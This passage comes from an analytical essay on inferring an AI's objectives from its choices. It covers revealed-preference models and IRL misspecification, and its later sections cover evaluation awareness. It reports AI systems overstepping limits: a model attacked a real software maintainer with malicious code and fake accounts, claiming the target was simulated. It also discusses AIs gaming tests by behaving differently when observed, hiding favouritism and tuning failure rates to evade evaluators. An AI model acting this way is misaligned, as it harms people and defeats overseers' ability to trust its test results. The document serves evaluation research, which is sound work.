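Suppose the evaluator has solved all these problems and knows that the AI wants patients to recover and has accurate beliefs about each treatment's effects in the hospital where it works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that the AI's choices may still be impossible to predict once something in the hospital changes.

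In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease, and recovery also depends on blood pressure. We can describe this with five equally common types of patient, two of which naturally have good blood pressure. Treatment A cures one of these two types and one of the other three. Treatment B cures both of the first two and one of the other three. The AI knows these rates and chooses B, which cures three of the five types instead of two.

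The hospital then gives every patient a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Nothing changes for the two types that had it already, but nobody has seen how the other three respond to either treatment with good blood pressure. The AI can't safely assume that they will respond like the first two, because whatever gave those patients good blood pressure, such as their general fitness, may also affect their recovery. Two AIs with the same experience could therefore expect different results:

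| Types that recover, out of five | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, observed | 2 | 3 |
| After it, as the first AI expects | 1 | 4 |
| After it, as the second AI expects | 4 | 2 |

Both AIs want patients to recover, and both chose B before the change. Afterward, the first still chooses B and the second switches to A. Each AI continues to maximize the intended objective, so the persistence claim can hold even though the evaluator can't predict what either AI will do.

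To rule out a treatment, the evaluator needs to show that its best possible result is worse than another treatment's worst. Treatment A certainly cures one of the two familiar types and treatment B cures both, but either might cure anywhere from none to all of the three other types. A therefore cures one to four of the five types, and B cures two to five. The AI could reasonably expect A to be better by up to two types (40 percentage points) or B to be better by up to four (80 points), so the evaluator can rule out neither.

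Whether the evaluator can rule out a choice depends on how many patients already have good blood pressure. Let *q* be the share who naturally do, and suppose that B still cures all of them and A half. After the change, B cures at least *q* of all patients, while A cures at most *q*/2 + (1 − *q*). The evaluator can rule out A if B's minimum exceeds A's maximum, which requires *q* to be more than two thirds. In the example, *q* is only 40%, so the evaluator can't rule out A. Bellot and colleagues prove that such a comparison is exact for changes like this one, which set a variable to a known value. If the comparison doesn't rule out a choice, the AI would make that choice under some set of beliefs consistent with everything observed.

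Under weaker assumptions, the observed choices limit the AI's expectations less. If its beliefs about the original hospital can be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions), it could expect A to beat B by up to 55 percentage points, rather than 40. If the AI instead maximizes a proxy for health that agrees with the real measure at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy, the limit is 64 points. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to health, the observed choices don't limit the AI's expectations at all.

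The same happens if the AI learns that blood pressure will work differently in a new hospital, but neither it nor the evaluator knows how. Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of data from the old hospital can rule out any choice in the new one. Information about the new hospital's patients or experience in several environments can narrow the possibilities. The most direct solution is to let the AI learn how patients on the second drug respond to each treatment, and to observe its choices for them, before the hospital gives the drug to everyone.

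## When the AI reasons imperfectly

An AI can have the right objective and still choose badly because it doesn't search or calculate well enough. Suppose a household asks its AI assistant to buy the cheapest olive oil, and the assistant buys a $9 bottle although the shop listed one for $6. The assistant may favor the $9 brand, or it may have looked for the cheapest bottle and stopped after the first page of results.

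The assistant places the same order whether it favors the brand or is looking for the cheapest bottle and failing to find it. The difference will show once the developers improve its search. An assistant looking for the cheapest bottle will then find it, while one that favors the brand will keep buying that brand and may find it in more shops.

### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward and a planner. The reward gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward into a policy, with whatever skill and biases the agent has. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out which planner and reward produced it. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want, but its argument also applies when the observed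 agent is an AI.

Suppose a delivery robot always takes the pavement when it could cross the lawn. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this:

| Reward for pavement | Reward for lawn | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the route with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the route with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the pavement whatever the rewards are |

We can build the same three pairs for any policy by giving one value to whatever the agent does in each situation and another to everything else. Testing the robot on more maps doesn't help, because the pairs can predict the same behavior on every map. The earlier ambiguity about the two garages was less serious, since a direct road to each garage would resolve it. Here, any reward fits the robot's behavior if we combine it with a planner that ignores rewards.

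Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy turns it into a program for any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

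Simplicity can't distinguish an objective from its opposite either. If we take the true pair, reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back, the behavior stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. (These results assume an ordinary programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest program.)

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the three simple ones for a human agent, so a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answer. Their main reason is that a realistic planner has to include the size of every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture may be less plausible for an AI with a simple objective, but the result about reversed signs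 does not depend on it.

It matters which pair is correct if an update improves the planner, or if someone infers the reward and gives it to a more capable system to maximize. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with the second case. They cite a proof that a system with no information about the reward can't avoid the risk of a large shortfall by choosing a cautious policy. For any policy, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy for that reward by at least half the largest shortfall possible.

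### Which assumptions choices can test

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward will let an observer infer the rest from enough data. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people must already share some, because people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree.

Choices can test some of these assumptions but not others. Suppose an evaluator assumes that, between any two dishes, an assistant picks the one it prefers 80% of the time. Each dish must then win either 80% or 20% of its comparisons with any other, so a dish that wins 60% of its comparisons with another refutes the assumption. But if every frequency is 80% or 20%, the record also fits an assistant with the opposite ranking that picks the dish it likes less 80% of the time. So the evaluator has to assume that the assistant usually picks what it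 prefers. This seems reasonable, unless the assistant makes mistakes on purpose.

Evaluators can learn more by making the problem easier without changing what is at stake. If the assistant buys the $6 bottle when the shop sorts the list by price, its earlier mistake was probably a failure to search. If it buys the $9 bottle even when the page shows only those two bottles, it probably favors the brand. This reasoning assumes that the easier problem leaves the assistant's objective unchanged, which may not hold. The medical models in Yamin and colleagues' study seemed to change their priorities when the prompt stated the true probability of illness.

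Evaluators can also measure the planner on tasks with known answers. They could ask the assistant many times to find the cheapest of 50 bottles, and record how often it succeeds when that bottle is on the first page and when it is on the fourth. They could then allow for these error rates when interpreting orders whose objective they don't know, but they would have to assume that the assistant searches as hard when placing those orders as it does in the tests.

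### Limited attention

Economists have developed several models of imperfect reasoning that permit some contradictory choices and rule out others. In *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012), the agent has a stable ranking but applies it only to the options it notices. Without any restriction on what the agent notices, this model would fit all behavior, because the agent might notice only the option it chooses. *Revealed Attention* therefore assumes that removing an option the agent hadn't noticed does not change which other options it notices. An assistant that reads only the first page of results meets this condition, since removing a product from the second page leaves the first page unchanged.

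Under this condition, inconsistent choices can reveal a preference. Suppose an assistant picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and curry, but picks curry when salad is sold out. If the assistant hadn't noticed the salad on the full menu, removing the salad wouldn't have changed its choice. So it must have noticed the salad and preferred the soup to the salad.

If an agent's choices never contradict each other, an evaluator can't infer anything about its ranking from them, because the agent may have noticed only one option each time. One solution is to assume that the agent always considers at least two options, in which case its choices between pairs reveal the whole ranking. Another is to collect evidence of what the agent paid attention to. For people, Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye-tracking and records of online browsing. For an AI agent, the evaluator could check which product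 pages it opened, although opening a page doesn't prove that the agent considered the product.

The model can reverse the conclusion we would draw by counting choices. Suppose an assistant reads only the first page of a shop's website, which has room for two products. It buys pea soup when the shop has pea, leek, tomato and bean. When leek sells out it buys tomato, and when pea sells out as well it buys bean. By the same reasoning as before, it prefers pea to leek and tomato to pea, and therefore tomato to leek. But it never buys tomato while leek is in stock, because the shop then puts tomato on the second page. An evaluator who ignored attention would conclude that the assistant prefers leek to tomato.

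With only three options, no set of choices can refute this model. Only removing an option from the full menu can reveal a preference, and that preference is always for the option the agent chose from the full menu. With four options, two reversals can contradict each other. Suppose the assistant picks soup from soup, salad and curry, but curry when salad is gone. It also picks salad from soup, salad and pasta, but pasta when soup is gone. The first reversal implies that it prefers soup to salad, and the second implies the opposite, so no stable ranking fits these choices, even allowing for limited attention.

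### Shortlisting

In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti study agents that apply two criteria in a fixed order. The first criterion eliminates some options, and the second picks from those that remain. For example, a cautious investor might reject portfolios that are too risky compared with others available, then choose the remaining portfolio with the highest expected return.

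Suppose an assistant rules out any dish that is much less healthy than another on the menu, then buys the cheapest dish left. Salad is much healthier than curry, but neither differs much from soup in healthiness. Curry costs $3, soup $4 and salad $5.

| Menu | Dropped for health | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, salad | None | Soup |
| Salad, curry | Curry | Salad |
| Soup, curry | None | Curry |
| Soup, salad, curry | Curry | Soup |

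The pairwise choices form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them. Shortlisting permits this cycle, and the choices show part of how the assistant decides. Curry beats soup when they are the only two dishes but loses on the full menu, so another dish must have eliminated it by the first criterion. Soup can't have done so, because it would then also have beaten curry when the two were alone, so it must have been salad. Curry must beat soup by the second criterion, because otherwise it would have eliminated soup from the full menu. The choices don't show which criterion puts soup ahead of salad.

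If an assistant that shortlists picks soup over salad and over curry, it must also pick soup from the full menu. Since soup won both pairwise choices, neither salad nor curry can eliminate it by the first criterion, and each loses to it by either the first criterion or the second.

There are 24 possible records of choices from these four menus. A stable ranking fits 6 of them, shortlisting fits 12 and limited attention fits all 24. An agent that chose at random would therefore pass the shortlisting test half the time. Larger sets of options make such tests more demanding. *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) proves that, for most models of this kind in the literature, the share of possible choice functions a model can explain approaches zero as the number of options grows.

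Even if a model fits, another may fit equally well. Limited attention explains the choices in the table in two ways:

| Explanation | Ranking, best first | What the assistant overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Curry, soup, salad | Curry, whenever salad is available |
| Limited attention | Soup, salad, curry | Soup, when curry is the only alternative |
| Shortlisting | No single ranking | Nothing |

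Under both limited-attention explanations, the assistant ranks soup above salad, but it ranks curry first under one and last under the other. If the household likes curry best, helping the assistant notice every dish would solve the problem in the first case and make it worse in the second. The evaluator could investigate which explanation is right by having the assistant describe every dish before it chooses.

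### Tests on incomplete records

Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices from every possible menu fit shortlisting if and only if they satisfy two conditions. First, if the agent picks the same option from two menus, it must also pick that option from the two menus combined. Second, if it picks *x* when only *x* and *y* are available, and also picks *x* from a larger menu containing *y*, it can't pick *y* from any part of the larger menu that includes both. But an evaluator rarely sees choices from every menu, and de Clippel and Rozen (2021) show in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* that checking a theory only on the observed menus can give the wrong answer.

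Suppose we see only the three choices between pairs: soup over salad, salad over curry and curry over soup. One theory is that the assistant always picks something from a menu, and never picks a dish if it prefers another one there. Each choice fits this theory on its own. But on the full menu, the assistant would prefer another dish to each of the three, so it could not choose anything. The three choices together therefore refute the theory, even though we never saw the assistant choose from the full menu.

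De Clippel and Rozen therefore count a record as consistent with a theory only if we can fill in choices for all the missing menus without violating the theory. Tests of ordinary maximization don't need this step, because a utility function that fits the observed choices also provides a choice from every other finite menu.

The missing menu can be hard to spot. In one of their examples, with dishes in place of letters, limited attention seems to fit six choices:

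| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Soup, pasta | Pasta |
| Pasta, pizza | Pizza |
| Soup, salad, curry | Curry |
| Soup, curry, pasta | Soup |
| Salad, curry, pasta | Salad |
| Salad, pasta, pizza | Pasta |

Removing curry from the fourth menu changes the choice from soup to pasta, so the assistant prefers soup to curry. But it picks curry from the third menu, so it must have overlooked soup there. Removing soup from that menu would then not change its choice, so it would have to pick curry from a menu of salad and curry.

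But removing salad from the last menu changes the choice from pasta to pizza, so the assistant prefers pasta to salad. It picks salad from the fifth menu, so it must have overlooked pasta there. By the same reasoning, it would have to pick salad from the menu of salad and curry. Since it can't pick both, limited attention doesn't fit the record.

De Clippel and Rozen prove that testing an arbitrary record for either limited attention or shortlisting is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every record. Evaluators who choose the menus can avoid this problem. For shortlisting, a fast test exists if the record includes every pair of options and every group of three whose pairwise choices form a cycle. Ten dishes have 45 pairs and at most 40 such groups, so 85 menus are enough, out of 1,013 possible menus of two or more dishes. For limited attention, evaluators can do this by also testing the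 menu of shared options whenever choices from two menus contradict each other.

### When the model of errors is slightly wrong

If an evaluator's model of how the AI turns its objective into behavior is slightly wrong, the inferred objective may be wrong too. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out how far behavior can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how large the resulting errors can be.

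They prove that if the evaluator is even slightly wrong about how heavily the agent discounts the future, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. The park bonuses from earlier show why. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, a bonus of 900 for entering a park and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later cancel, just as 9 and 10 did, so an evaluator who assumes this rate can't rule out a reward function that includes them.

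If each step actually counts for 89% as much as the one before, the penalty is worth only 890 when the robot enters, so every visit gains 10. Multiplying the bonus and the penalty by 100 raises the gain to 1,000. A robot that discounted at the true rate and maximized this inferred reward could spend its time going in and out of the park, although the observed robot never went there. Large enough bonuses can have this effect however small the mistake about discounting. A small mistake about where actions lead can do the same kind of damage.

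Small errors in measuring behavior can also matter. Suppose an assistant follows the Luce rule and picks soup over salad 50.1% of the time. If the evaluator estimates 49.9%, the inferred ranking is reversed. This does little harm if the evaluator only wants to predict the assistant's choices. But a system that always picked the higher dish in the inferred ranking would pick salad every time.

These worst-case results show that the standard methods can't guarantee a good answer when the model is slightly wrong, but they don't show that a typical answer will be bad. An evaluator with good reason to think the robot's reward depends only on the type of ground can exclude park bonuses. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, provided the true reward isn't excluded. They also find that, in the standard noisy models, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly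 if the evaluator's only error is the common one of misjudging how random the agent's choices are.

A wrong assumption about attention can be more serious. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, which found that mistakes about which options the agent was choosing from are sometimes catastrophic. In the olive oil example, an evaluator who assumes the assistant read every page will conclude that it prefers the $9 bottle to the $6 one.

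### Biases in language models

A model of an AI's errors should include the ones the AI actually makes. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 16 questions that psychologists had used to find biases in people. Six were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as how much to infer from a small sample.

One preference question describes the same outcomes first as gains and then as losses. In the first version, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing. Both versions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second,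 which expected utility over final amounts can't explain.

Bini and colleagues asked the largest model in each of four families every question 100 times. They classified an answer as human-like if it was irrational by their standard and matched what most people choose.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers | Belief questions with mostly rational answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
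| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

Larger and newer models tended to be more rational about beliefs but more human-like in their preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the preference questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2.

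Two tasks closer to finance showed the same pattern. When models forecast a random series from a chart, the smaller ones overestimated how long its movements would last, while the larger ones were close to correct. When they decided how much to invest in a stock, visually striking features of the price chart, which also influence people, affected the larger models more than the smaller ones.

Evaluators therefore can't assume that every kind of bias will shrink as models improve. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may partly explain the human-like preferences, though they did not test this. If they are right, this training might have taught the models to care about losses as people do, or to copy a human mistake. Evaluators can't tell which from the answers alone, and the difference matters to someone who wants an adviser that shares their attitude to losses but not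 their errors.

Telling the models to think like a rational investor who maximizes expected utility made their answers only modestly more rational. Adding other useful information to this instruction did not reduce the biases.

Rationality also varied by model family. Gemini models were 23 percentage points less likely than GPT models to answer the preference questions rationally, and Llama models were 25 points less likely than GPT models to answer the belief questions rationally. Evaluators should therefore not assume that two models have the same biases. All 12 models are also old, so evaluators should measure a current model's biases before using them to infer its values.

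## When the AI knows it is being tested

The tests described so far assume that an AI would make the same choices if nobody were recording them. This is usually safe to assume of supermarket shoppers, who have little reason to care what an economist infers from their purchases. An AI may have a reason to care, because developers can use what evaluators infer to decide whether to release, retrain or replace it.

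### Choosing with an observer in mind

*The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) studies people who care what an observer learns from their choices. In the paper's example, Alice may avoid the political blog she most wants to read and choose another, because reading her favorite would reveal her preference to whoever monitors her browsing.

Such an agent ranks pairs (*x*, *B*), where *x* is the option it chooses and *B* is the set of comparisons that the choice reveals. For example, choosing soup from a menu of soup, salad and curry reveals soup over salad and soup over curry. Cummings and colleagues consider two restrictions on the agent's preferences:

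- Monotone preferences: for any given option, the agent prefers to reveal less. If *B* is a proper subset of *B*′, then (*x*, *B*) is better than (*x*, *B*′).
- Separable preferences: the preferences are monotone, and if (*x*, *B*) is better than (*y*, *B*) for one set *B*, it is better for every set *B*.

An agent with separable preferences has an underlying ranking of the options, which it would follow if its choices didn't affect what the observer learned. An evaluator wants to know this ranking.

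Cummings and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing from the agent's choices about its underlying ranking of the options. For any record with one choice from each menu, and any strict ranking of the options, some separable preference explains every choice and has that underlying ranking. An assistant that always picks soup may therefore like soup least, and the evaluator can't rule this out by designing better menus. The result also holds if the agent expects the observer to allow for its dislike of being watched.

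The proof for monotone preferences starts with two requirements. On each recorded menu, the chosen option, paired with what it reveals, must rank above every rejected option, paired with what that option would have revealed. Monotonicity also requires that, when two pairs have the same option, the one with the smaller set of comparisons ranks higher. If these requirements contain no cycle, we can put all the pairs in a single ranking that meets them.

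On a menu of *n* options, every possible choice reveals *n* − 1 comparisons, so the requirements from menus link sets of equal size. The requirements from monotonicity always lead to a larger set. A cycle has to return to the size it started from, so it can't include any requirements from monotonicity. A cycle can't consist only of requirements from menus either. The comparisons in a pair determine its menu, so the whole cycle would have to stay on one menu. The requirements on a single menu can't form a cycle because they only rank the chosen option above the rejected ones.

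We can't infer the AI's underlying ranking from its choices, because that ranking compares (*x*, *B*) with (*y*, *B*), where the observer learns the same thing, *B*, in both cases. Choosing *x* reveals something different from choosing *y*, so no menu lets the AI choose between those two pairs.

### When the costs of exposure add up

Cummings and colleagues suggest a narrower model that data can refute. In this additive model, the agent assigns a value to each option and a fixed penalty to each comparison it reveals, then chooses the option with the highest value after subtracting the total penalty for what that choice reveals.

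Suppose an assistant is buying olive oil. Option *x* is an expensive brand that pays the assistant's developer a commission, *y* is a mid-priced brand, and *z* is the cheap brand the household asked for. The assistant values them at 5, 4 and 1. The penalty for revealing a comparison is 1, except that revealing *x* over *z* has a penalty of 3 because it exposes the favoritism.

| Menu | Score of *x* | Score of *y* | Score of *z* | Choice |
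|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y* | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Not available | *x* |
| *x*, *y*, *z* | 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | *y* |

The assistant picks *x* over *y* from the first menu and *y* over *x* from the second. It therefore fails an ordinary consistency test, even though its values and costs never change. An assistant with limited attention that overlooks *x* whenever *z* is available would make the same two choices.

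Additivity makes refutation possible because it links choices from different menus. Separable preferences can give each set of comparisons a penalty unrelated to those of other sets. With additive preferences, adding *z* to a menu always adds the same penalty to choosing *x*. The switch from *x* to *y* therefore shows that the penalty for revealing *x* over *z* is larger than the penalty for revealing *y* over *z*.

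Suppose there are three other brands, *a*, *b* and *c*. Adding *z* changes the choice from *a* to *b* on a menu of *a* and *b*, from *b* to *c* on a menu of *b* and *c*, and from *c* to *a* on a menu of *c* and *a*. The penalty for revealing *a* over *z* must then be larger than the penalty for revealing *b* over *z*, which must be larger than the penalty for revealing *c* over *z*, which must be larger than the penalty for revealing *a* over *z*. That is impossible, so these six choices refute the additive model.

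A linear program can test the model exactly. Cummings and colleagues warn that even writing the program down can take super-exponential time, but each recorded menu adds only one inequality per rejected option, so a hundred short menus should be manageable.

Even if the additive model fits, it may not show how the assistant ranks the options. The two olive oil choices also fit an assistant that values *x* at 4 and *y* at 5, if revealing a preference for *y* over *x* carries a penalty of 3 and everything else stays the same. This assistant chooses *x* from the first menu, where *x* scores 3 and *y* scores 2, and *y* from the second, where *x* scores 0 and *y* scores 1.

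### Behavior that depends on signs of testing

A system can behave differently in tests without caring what anyone learns from them. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. They also describe an experiment with digital organisms. To prevent rapid replication, researchers checked replication rates during particular episodes, but the organisms evolved to replicate rapidly in all the others.

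Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers any behavior of this kind. It describes an AI's policy as a probability for each action, given the history of the interaction and a signal *z* that is correlated with whether a test is taking place. It makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behavior only on a finite set of histories.
2. The possible objectives include some that make behavior depend on *z*.
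3. Two of the possible objectives lead to the same behavior on every tested history but to different behavior elsewhere.

No test of behavior on those histories can distinguish the two objectives, because every possible test result has the same probability under both. Santos-Grueiro describes this as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility.

The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption and would be the same if neither policy depended on *z*. In this respect the theorem restates the familiar point that a finite record leaves more than one objective in the identified set. The dependence on *z* matters because it takes away the usual remedy, which is to test more situations. If an assistant misbehaves only when ready meals cost 50 cents, the evaluator will catch it by testing that price. But if it misbehaves only when the account has a delivery address, and the evaluator's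 test accounts have none, the evaluator could test every combination of prices without seeing a bad order.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which agents cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always had visible guardrails in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent took a risky shortcut when the guardrails were missing. It failed in 0.008% of test episodes and 48% of episodes in use, while a reliable agent failed in 0.009% of test episodes and 0.024% of episodes in use. Santos-Grueiro also demonstrated the effect in a small language model, which followed one policy when the context signaled a test and another when it didn't. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the signals, the model gave the intended response only 16% of the time, mostly because it stopped answering in the expected format.

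The more an AI's observations reveal about whether it is being tested, the more its behavior can differ between tests and real use. Let *I* be the mutual information between the observations and the setting (test or real use). Santos-Grueiro shows that if the two settings are equally common, the probability of any behavior can differ between them by at most √(2*I*).

For example, suppose the only clue is a phrase that appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real tasks. Then *I* is about 0.02, and the probability of a bad order can differ by at most about 20 percentage points. If the AI can't tell the two settings apart, *I* is zero and its behavior must be the same in both. But weak clues add up over a long task. An AI that saw 25 independent clues this strong could guess the setting correctly about 85% of the time.

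### How well models recognize tests

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models can tell tests from real use in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test. The team scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI acted as an agent.

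Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tests and 12 newer models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. These scores may partly reflect writing style rather than signs of testing. All the models they compared rated real conversations written by Claude models as less test-like than other real conversations, and the identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

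These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they think about being tested unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues also summarize evidence on unprompted behavior. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. The most direct evidence that awareness affects behavior comes from studies in which changing the internal signals associated with awareness changed how safely the models behaved.

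### Replaying a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had an unusual chance to study this after its cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5 went beyond their intended scope in July 2026. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The model described the maintainer as a simulated persona. If it attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, the problem would be a mistaken belief, not a wrong objective.

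In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could reach the internet. They included up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once about four were included, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked in a separate conversation, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

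The model's answers about harm therefore did not predict what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues call its behavior "motivated reasoning" because the invalid arguments they found all favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue its task. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said doing so would harm real people.

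The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four others did so in between 0.3% and 8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The models' written reasoning shows why these figures are hard to interpret:

- GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. It might attack less if it believed that the consequences were real.
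- Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less, but suspected such a test much more often. They may be better aligned, or just better at recognizing tests.
- When GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Its clean record may therefore say little about what it would do if attacking were easier.

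An AI that thinks nothing in a test is real may behave worse than it would in use, while one that thinks evaluators are checking its alignment may behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use. This seems right, since a model that attacks targets it thinks are fake is dangerous if it easily persuades itself that real targets are fake.

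### Tests the AI can't tell from real use

Kovařík and colleagues show how much the evidence from a passed safety test depends on whether the AI can recognize tests. In their scenario, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. People then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. A simple safety argument rests on the assumption that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the situation. Such an assistant would almost certainly fail, so passing would be strong evidence that the assistant is aligned.

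If a misaligned assistant recognizes every test, it always passes, and the company learns nothing from a pass. Now suppose the assistant can't recognize tests, but chooses its failure rate to write as much insecure code as possible after release. A higher rate means more insecure code after release, but makes the assistant less likely to pass. The best rate for this purpose works out to about one in 1,000.

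| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Expected failures in use after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of the time everywhere | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognizes every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Can't recognize tests, chooses its rate | 37% | 27% | 10 |

Hiding the tests makes a misaligned assistant that passes 1,000 times less damaging. A pass still isn't conclusive, because the chance of misalignment falls only to 27%.

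Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study this kind of testing in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, where the evaluator can't punish the AI. They find that tests can expose a misaligned AI before release and restrain it afterward, because it can't tell whether a task is real. With enough tests, the evaluator can make either effect as strong as desired. Tests can still expose a misaligned AI if it has some clues that it is being tested.

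It is difficult to build tests that an AI can't recognize as tests. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures. One way to make tests more realistic is to take a real conversation, remove the AI's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. But when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the original model's style still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test.

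Developers can instead try to train the AI to rely less on signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026) did this in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*. The training reduced test-dependent failures in three constructed cases without measurably reducing usefulness. However, stronger training sometimes brought failures back, and the method can't guarantee that they are gone.

### Checking real use

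The most reliable way to make a test look like real use is to check real use. For example, a household could review a random sample of the orders its assistant places. These orders have real consequences, and nothing distinguishes the ones that will be reviewed from the rest when the assistant places them. The bounds on rare failures from random sampling then apply to ordinary use, as long as the assistant's situation doesn't change.

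Even so, good behavior may reflect the risk of being caught. Suppose an AI gains 1 by deviating from the intended objective when nobody observes it, and loses 9 when somebody does. If it thinks the chance of observation is *p*, its expected gain from deviating is

(1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 1 − 10*p*.

It therefore complies if it thinks the chance *p* of being observed is at least 10%. In general, an AI that gains *g* from not complying if unobserved, and loses *L* if observed, complies when *p* is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*).

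When the chance of observation is above 10%, compliance shows the AI's incentives rather than its values. An AI that shares the intended objective complies whatever the chance, because it gains nothing by deviating. Above 10%, the AI with a different objective complies too, so the two produce the same record. If the reviews stop, only the AI that shares the intended objective continues to comply.

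We can view the olive oil assistant the same way. If it thinks the chance of observation is *p*, then on the full menu the commission brand is worth 5 − 4*p* to it and the mid-priced brand 4 − 2*p*. It buys the commission brand when *p* is below 50% and the mid-priced brand when *p* is above 50%. Its choices reveal its underlying ranking of the two brands when it thinks nobody is watching, but not when it thinks it is being observed.

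An evaluator can learn more about an AI's values by reviewing fewer tasks. Suppose the AI knows that the evaluator checks only 1% of tasks, chosen at random. An AI that deviates whenever the chance of review is below 10% will deviate every time, so if there are 10,000 tasks, the evaluator will review about 100 and find a deviation in each. A clean record at a 1% review rate is therefore better evidence of good values than a clean record at 20%. It is still not conclusive, because an AI with bad values would also comply at 1% if getting caught would lose it at least 99 times what it would gain from an undetected deviation.

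Signs of observation weaken the incentive. Suppose the AI correctly recognizes 80% of observed tasks and mistakes 20% of unobserved ones for observed. When a task looks unobserved, the odds that someone is watching are a quarter of what they would be without the signs. To keep the chance of observation at 10% for tasks that look unobserved, the evaluator would have to observe about 31% of all tasks.

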